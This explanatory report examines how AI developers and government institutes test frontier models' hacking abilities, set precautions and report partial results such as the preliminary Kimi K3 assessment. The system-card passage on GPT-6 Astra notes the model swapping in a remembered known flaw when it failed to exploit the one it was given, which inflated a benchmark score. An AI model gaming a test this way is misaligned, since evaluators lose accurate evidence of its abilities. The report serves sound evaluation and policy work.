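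Reports from individual projects were mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Both reports could be accurate, because curl's maintainers had reportedly already searched their code with several AI tools, which would have left fewer flaws to find.

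Epoch AI agrees with the skeptics that Mythos Preview may not be a large advance in finding flaws, since earlier models were already good at it. It thinks the model's main improvements in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgment of how serious a flaw is. It disagrees with the skeptics about exploits, where it considers Mythos Preview clearly better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI expects defenders would have to patch software much faster if such models became widely available. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch, which the skeptics cite, is weak evidence against this, because GPT-5.5 is less capable at exploits and its public version has safeguards.

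### How developers use tests to set precautions

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government says extra precautions apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds of its members, which are large AI developers. Most concern either helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or automating attacks from start to finish. The forum says a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has reached a threshold, so developers should combine several kinds of evidence, though it doesn't say how much is enough.

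The table gives four thresholds from the forum's list of January 2026. The last column shows why ExploitBench couldn't settle any of them.

| Threshold | Ability it describes | What ExploitBench doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Finding flaws; helping a person |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Taking over a well-protected company network automatically | Almost everything except writing exploits |
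| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finding flaws; whole attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks on such targets from only a general goal | Finding flaws; systems other than V8; whole attacks |

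In February 2026, OpenAI used three tests to screen for the High level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) matches each test to one of the three skills from OpenAI's review of past incidents: CTFs for finding and exploiting flaws, CVE-Bench for consistency, and cyber ranges for whole attacks. The tests have no active defenders and cover limited kinds of target, so excelling on all three is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to count as High.

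GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was at the High level, but the results were enough for it to apply the precautions because it couldn't rule this out.

The same rule means that a model can avoid the High rating by falling short on one test. GPT-5.2-Codex did so two months earlier, when OpenAI judged that it lacked the necessary consistency. But the two models scored 87% and 90% on CVE-Bench, the test linked to consistency. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but such a small difference is a poor reason to treat one model as safer than another.

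Clearing a model this way also assumes that it fails a test because it lacks the skill. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two cyber ranges that the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved, even though a single success in 16 attempts would have counted as a pass. The newer model may have lacked a skill its predecessor had, been unlucky, or needed a different set-up.

OpenAI has often added precautions without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, so the company began planning as though each new model could reach the High level. GPT-5.6 Sol later fell short of the Critical level because it produced no complete exploit by itself, though it found flaws and parts of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers.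 OpenAI still strengthened its safeguards and released the model in phases, partly because benchmark thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

Anthropic's current policy has no fixed set of cyber tests. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, lists four thresholds for catastrophic risk. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one automated research. None is specific to cyberattacks, though the forum's January list included a cyber threshold for Anthropic. For each threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is under control, but it doesn't require particular test scores. This leaves room for new evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.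 Even without a cyber threshold, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability.

### The costs of the two errors

Clearing a dangerous model can lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened, while restricting a harmless one deprives people of a useful tool, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and at first it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security tasks. Such limits can deny defenders large time savings. According to Epoch AI, the security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks.

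Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the net harm from releasing it if it is, and C the cost of restricting it if it isn't. Releasing the model has an expected cost of qL, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − q)C. Release is the better choice only if

q < C / (C + L)

Suppose the harm from releasing a dangerous model would be 20 times the loss from restricting a harmless one. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model. If these steps prevent 90% of the harm, the remaining harm is twice the loss from restricting a harmless model, and release makes sense when the probability that the model is dangerous is below 33%. If the developer releases the weights openly, it can't take them back, so the harm stays at 20 times the loss and the limit falls to about 5%.

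Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous and runs one narrow test. Dangerous models succeed on it 60% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time.

| Test result | Probability that the model is dangerous | Hosted release (limit 33%) | Open-weight release (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model succeeds | 72% | Restrict | Restrict |
| Model fails | 16% | Release | Restrict |

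The model's failure on the test is evidence of safety, since it cuts the probability of danger almost in half. That is enough evidence to justify a hosted release but not an open-weight one. To justify releasing the weights, the test would have to miss no more than about 10% of dangerous models, rather than the current 40%. A test of one skill is unlikely to be that sensitive, because a model can be dangerous for reasons unrelated to that skill.

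These numbers are invented, and people disagree about the real ones. The main argument for a less cautious limit is that restricting one model achieves little if attackers can download another that is just as good. This is persuasive for a model that is clearly weaker than those already available, but less so for Kimi K3, which appeared to be stronger than any earlier open-weight model. Even if an ability eventually spreads, as the RUSI commentary expects, a delay gives defenders time to fix flaws.

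Developers can also use arguments of this kind as an excuse, since each can point to the others. Anthropic's policy therefore requires explicit approval from its board and its oversight trust when such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

### What a partial result can justify

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can act on early results without treating them as final. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of striking evaluation results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules, increased monitoring, and planned further tests with government agencies and safety organizations.

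The further tests mattered because familiarity with old flaws may have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI also tested Astra on newer flaws and had its experts ask the model to attack a browser and an operating system without hints. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. It broke into a version of the browser that lacked its full protections after 29 hours, and into the official version 12 hours later. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

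On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The expert tests were strong evidence because they closely matched the threshold, which involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Interpreting the results still required some judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" such systems, while the experts' tests involved few targets and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones.

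A narrow test can show that a model is dangerous in a particular way if the task is close enough to a real attack, such as breaking into the current version of a widely used browser. An attacker needs only one workable route to cause harm, so one such result is enough to justify precautions. Showing that a model is safe to release requires evidence about all the important routes, including those in which a person supplies the skills the model lacks.

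The assessment of Kimi K3 came out while Moonshot could still have held back the weights. The results justified asking for a delay, running broader tests and warning companies with weakly protected networks, but they could not show that the model was safe to release, because the tests left out important skills and Kimi K3 might have done better with a different set-up. Most of the precautions OpenAI took with Astra depended on controlling the weights, so Moonshot would not be able to use them after the release.

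A narrow test can support releasing a model if the result is far enough below the level of concern. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under its standard protections if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from its thresholds. The margin has to allow for chance, skills the test omits and any better scaffolds. A developer that hosts its model can accept a smaller margin if it retests every few months and adds restrictions when the results change. For open weights, the margin also has to allow for every scaffold and modification that anyone might develop later.

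## How should an evaluator report a partial assessment?

AISI and CAISI put the word "preliminary" in the title of their Kimi K3 assessment and again in its main finding. Further down the page, CAISI explained that Kimi K3's overall cyber score had a wide confidence interval because it came from a single benchmark. Both warnings were accurate, but neither was widely repeated. The next day, the subheading of Shen's article in the South China Morning Post gave "Kimi K3's overall score of 32.2 per cent", which was its result on ExploitBench. The US Commerce Secretary cited the assessment as evidence that Kimi K3 trails American models, without limiting the claim to hacking.

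Shen's article is clearly about hacking and names ExploitBench, so a careful reader could work out what the 32.2% measured. CAISI's page also made the mistake easy, because it shows its estimate of Kimi K3's "overall cyber capability" only as a point on a chart. A journalist who wanted a number had little to use except the ExploitBench percentage. The Commerce Secretary's version left out the more basic fact that the two tests covered only hacking, so they can't show how a model compares at mathematics or writing.

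Calling the results "preliminary" could not have prevented either error, because the word means that a result may change, not that it covers only part of the subject.

### How often do benchmark papers justify their claims?

Benchmark researchers often claim more than their tests support. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts checked those by hand and kept 445. For each paper, the experts recorded the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and its creators' claims.

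About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. In 61% of papers, the ability combined several others, as overall cyber capability does. 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators claimed, and 35% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

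These figures describe papers that introduce benchmarks, not reports by evaluators who use them, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The percentages are also approximate. For the 46 papers that two experts read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Four of the review's eight recommendations bear directly on claims that are broader than the test:

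- define the ability, say which parts of it the test excludes, and measure its components separately;
- choose tasks that represent the whole range of possible tasks;
- report the uncertainty of every main score;
- explain why the test is a valid measure, including how it compares with existing tests of similar abilities.

Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They consider the benchmark generally valid for measuring grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity where people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Inferring overall cyber capability from results on browser exploits is the same kind of step.

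### Current guidance on reporting

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces CAISI's draft advice for evaluators, NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, the draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty and not to generalize too far from their results. One of its practices is called "Report Qualified Claims". Public comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

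The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) identifies two gaps in NIST's draft that matter for partial assessments. The draft lacks guidance on when to retest a model and pays too little attention to readers without technical training, such as insurers who use the results to set terms.

The UK and the US also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members published joint advice in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats several items from Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word, including the advice to "acknowledge any excluded aspects". But it doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers evaluators to other guidance for tests of agents. All the hands-on hacking tests discussed here are tests of agents.

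The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and set out 28 criteria for reporting the results of dangerous-capability benchmarks. A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion. Outsiders can also apply the criteria, as Reed (2025) did to reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

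McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, and most of it needs little change. A cyber report should still give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the token limits and the number of runs. It should also state the score that would show a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator set that score before running the test. The threat descriptions would need to specify an attacker, a type of target and the skills the attacker lacks, instead of a pathogen and a laboratory. The criteria on human graders matter less, because software can check whether an exploit works.

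McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators who used only some of a test's questions how they chose them. This criterion should also cover how evaluators who ran only some of their usual tests chose which to run. As written, it could give the Kimi K3 assessment full credit for running all 41 ExploitBench tasks, even though the institutes had skipped most of their other tests.

STREAM also has a useful rule that information counts only if it appears in the report itself. Readers usually won't look up three earlier documents to understand a score. But a high mark on STREAM means only that the reporting is thorough, and the test itself may still be poor.

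### A checklist for partial assessments

The guidance and the Kimi K3 case together suggest seven things to report. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of their criteria took only a few sentences to answer, and the same should be true of these.

1. List the completed tests and the missing ones. The list should name skills as well as benchmarks, because few readers know what CTF-Archive or CVE-Bench covers. It should also mention skills that a completed test appears to cover but doesn't. An attack on a simulated network, for example, may carry no penalty for setting off alarms. Evaluators can do this without giving away secret tests. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, suggests describing how a sensitive test was built and checked, perhaps with made-up examples. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the details to an independent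 body that can vouch for them.

2. Explain why the other tests are missing, and say whether the choice came before the results. Lack of time doesn't normally bias a score, but dropping a test because of its result does. Suppose a model's ability varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, as in the earlier calculations. An evaluator who ran four benchmarks and published only the model's best would overstate its ability by about 0.51 logits on average, or 90 points on CAISI's scale, and nothing in the error bar would reveal it. An evaluator can avoid suspicion by publishing an order of priority in advance, so that everyone knows which test it will run first if it can run only one.

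3. Describe the conditions of each run. Readers need the model version and who hosted it, the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts, the rule for combining them and the state of the safeguards. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, followed a sensible rule for studies that left out such details, which was to keep only a narrower claim in words. A reader can treat an evaluator's report the same way. Without the conditions, "Model A scored 32%" supports little more than "Model A can do some of these tasks".

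4. Say what each error bar covers. An error bar can describe how much the score would change if the evaluator repeated the same tasks, used different tasks of the same kind, or tested other kinds of hacking. ISED recommends intervals for different tasks of the same kind. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. This is a good default for a benchmark score, but it is too narrow for an overall score based on one benchmark. A plain label, such as "if we had used other browser flaws", would help more readers than "95% CI".

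5. Mark an overall score as measured or extrapolated. In its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI put three asterisks beside a CTF-Archive score that it had estimated from some of the puzzles. An overall score estimated from one benchmark is a much larger extrapolation and needs at least as clear a mark, on the chart itself as well as in the text.

6. State what result would change the conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues ask for this and for whether the evaluator registered it in advance. For Kimi K3, the obvious choice is CTF-Archive. The institutes could have said that a score above 65%, about level with Mythos Preview, would make them doubt that Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking generally, and that a score below 30%, well under GLM-5.2's 39%, would make them doubt that it was ahead of that model. This also turns an overall estimate into a prediction that someone can check.

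7. Say when a fuller test is due. The report should give a date, or an event such as the release of the weights, and an expiry date in case the fuller test never happens. Later changes to the report need a dated list. STREAM includes forecasts of how much a model might improve with better tools, over three to six months for most models and 12 to 24 months for those with open weights, which people can keep improving after the release.

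### How the Kimi K3 assessment does

The table marks CAISI's page on each item. It takes account of AISI's plans only for the last one.

| Item | Done? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completed and missing tests | Partly | CAISI names both tests and explains what The Last Ones (TLO) leaves out, but does not list the usual tests that the institutes skipped |
| Reason and timing of the choice | Partly | CAISI mentions the hosting, but not how it limited testing or whether the choice came before the results |
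| Conditions | Partly | CAISI gives the token limit and number of attempts for TLO and explains the safeguards, but does not name the scaffold or say how many times it ran ExploitBench |
| Error bars | Partly | CAISI gives the confidence level and explains why Kimi K3's overall interval is wider, but not whether it allows for differences between kinds of test |
| Measured or extrapolated | Mostly | CAISI says clearly that the overall estimate comes from ExploitBench alone, but not in the summary or the chart's caption |
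| What would change the conclusion | No | CAISI names no such result |
| Date of a fuller test | Partly | AISI planned broader tests after the weights came out, but CAISI's page has no plan or date |

The institutes did several things well. They published within a week of the model's release. They reported that Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, which kept readers from taking the 32% to mean that the model could take over a browser engine a third of the time. They also put the limits of the simulated network directly after their claim about attacks on real companies, so anyone who quotes that paragraph is likely to include the limits.

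The most important caveat on the page, the explanation of the wide interval, is harder to find. It comes after the main findings and the first chart, in a paragraph about the scoring method. The relevant chart's caption calls the comparison preliminary but does not mention that Kimi K3's position depends on one benchmark. News sites often copy a chart without the text around it, as The Decoder did with one from this assessment, so a caveat about a chart belongs inside the image.

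CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published nearly three months earlier, was better on several of these points. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it named the scaffold, the token budgets and the hardware. It put the overall score at the bottom of a table of results for each benchmark. It also warned that its scores on one software engineering test tended to be lower than other evaluators'. So CAISI already knew how to report most of what is missing from the Kimi K3 page. For Kimi K3, it probably had less time, and it did not control the hosting.

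The 12 August update was a chance to fill some of the gaps. Without a list of changes, someone who had quoted the July version couldn't tell whether the quotation was still accurate.

ISED also advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and their interest in the result. CAISI, which compared a Chinese model with American ones, is part of the US Commerce Department. This is clear from the page, and AISI's involvement provides some independence. But readers have more reason to want the choice of tests explained when the head of the department cites the result.

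### A model statement

The institutes could have stated their overall finding like this:

> Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading US models in two preliminary hacking tests. It earned 32% of the points for turning known browser flaws into attacks, while those models averaged 76%. It also completed one of ten attacks on a simulated company network with no defenders, while the best of those models completed seven. We have not yet run our usual tests of other skills, such as attacking websites and reverse engineering, so any estimate of its overall hacking ability is an extrapolation from the browser test. We chose these two tests before seeing any results and will publish results from the others by 30 September.

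The date in the last sentence is invented, and only the institutes know whether the first half of that sentence would have been true. If they chose the tests after seeing some results, they should say so instead.

The statement puts each limit in the same sentence as the claim it limits. The first sentence begins with "two preliminary hacking tests", so an official quoting it would have to deliberately remove the subject to make it a claim about AI in general. The 32% appears with a description of what the points were for, and the word "overall" appears only beside "extrapolation". Someone can still misquote the statement, but copying a sentence unchanged no longer produces an error.

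It leaves out GLM-5.2 because a short statement can make only one comparison clearly. The report could add in its next line that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests.

### An overall score, a profile or neither?

An evaluator with results from one or two tests can publish an overall score with a wide interval, publish only the separate scores, or withhold an overall score until it has run more tests.

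An overall score is useful mainly because it allows comparisons between models that took different tests. An old model may never have attempted ExploitBench, and CAISI's scale is the only way to compare Kimi K3 with that model or with the trend in US models. Officials also want to know how a model compares in general, and if the evaluator doesn't tell them, someone else will answer less carefully. Bean and colleagues accept that combining several measures can be useful when no single one is adequate.

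With only one benchmark, however, there are no other results to combine it with, so the calculation converts Kimi K3's ExploitBench result into a position on a broader scale without adding information about the model. A wide interval represents the uncertainty fairly if it allows for differences between kinds of test, but readers tend to notice the point estimate first and then compare it with estimates from other tests.

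A profile keeps the scores apart and leaves the gaps visible. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, part of it might look like this:

| Skill | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 32% | 24% |
| Attacking a simulated company network (average step in TLO) | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Solving hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | Not tested | 39% |
| Avoiding detection | Not tested | Not tested |

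A browser developer can look at the first row, and a company with unpatched machines can look at the second. Keeping the rows separate also makes it clear that neither covers all of hacking. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend a similar separation after auditing public evidence on ten models, but mainly between capability, safe behavior and developers' openness. Those three differ more from one another than two hacking tests do, so the argument against combining them is weaker when applied to hacking scores.

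Profiles have problems too. Developers and critics can each quote only the row that best supports their case. Readers may average the rows, which gives easy and hard tests equal weight. The rows also change as new tests replace saturated ones, which makes it difficult to see whether models are improving.

The argument for withholding an overall figure is that people tend to remember the first number they see. If the fuller tests later show that Kimi K3 is stronger than it first appeared, many people who saw the July chart will never see the correction. An underestimate is especially harmful for an open-weight model, because it may reassure people just before an irreversible release.

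But saying nothing would also have had drawbacks. The assessment came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. A report in August could have helped companies defend themselves, but it could not have influenced the release. In the meantime, people would have relied on other sources, including the developer's own results, which can be flattering, as DeepSeek's were for V4 Pro. The wait could also have been much longer than planned, since neither institute appears to have published a fuller evaluation of Kimi K3 by early December.

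An evaluator can publish results without giving an overall number. For Kimi K3, the best choice would have been to publish the profile immediately, with the model statement above it, and to leave the model off the combined chart until it had taken at least one more kind of test. Readers would have lost very little, because the assessment mainly compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading US models, which had all taken the same two tests.

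An overall estimate is more useful when the models being compared have no test in common. The evaluator could then draw the interval as a bar with no dot in the middle, make it wide enough to allow for differences between kinds of test, and label it "estimated from one benchmark". Kimi K3's bar would probably have sat below those of the leading US models and overlapped heavily with GLM-5.2's.
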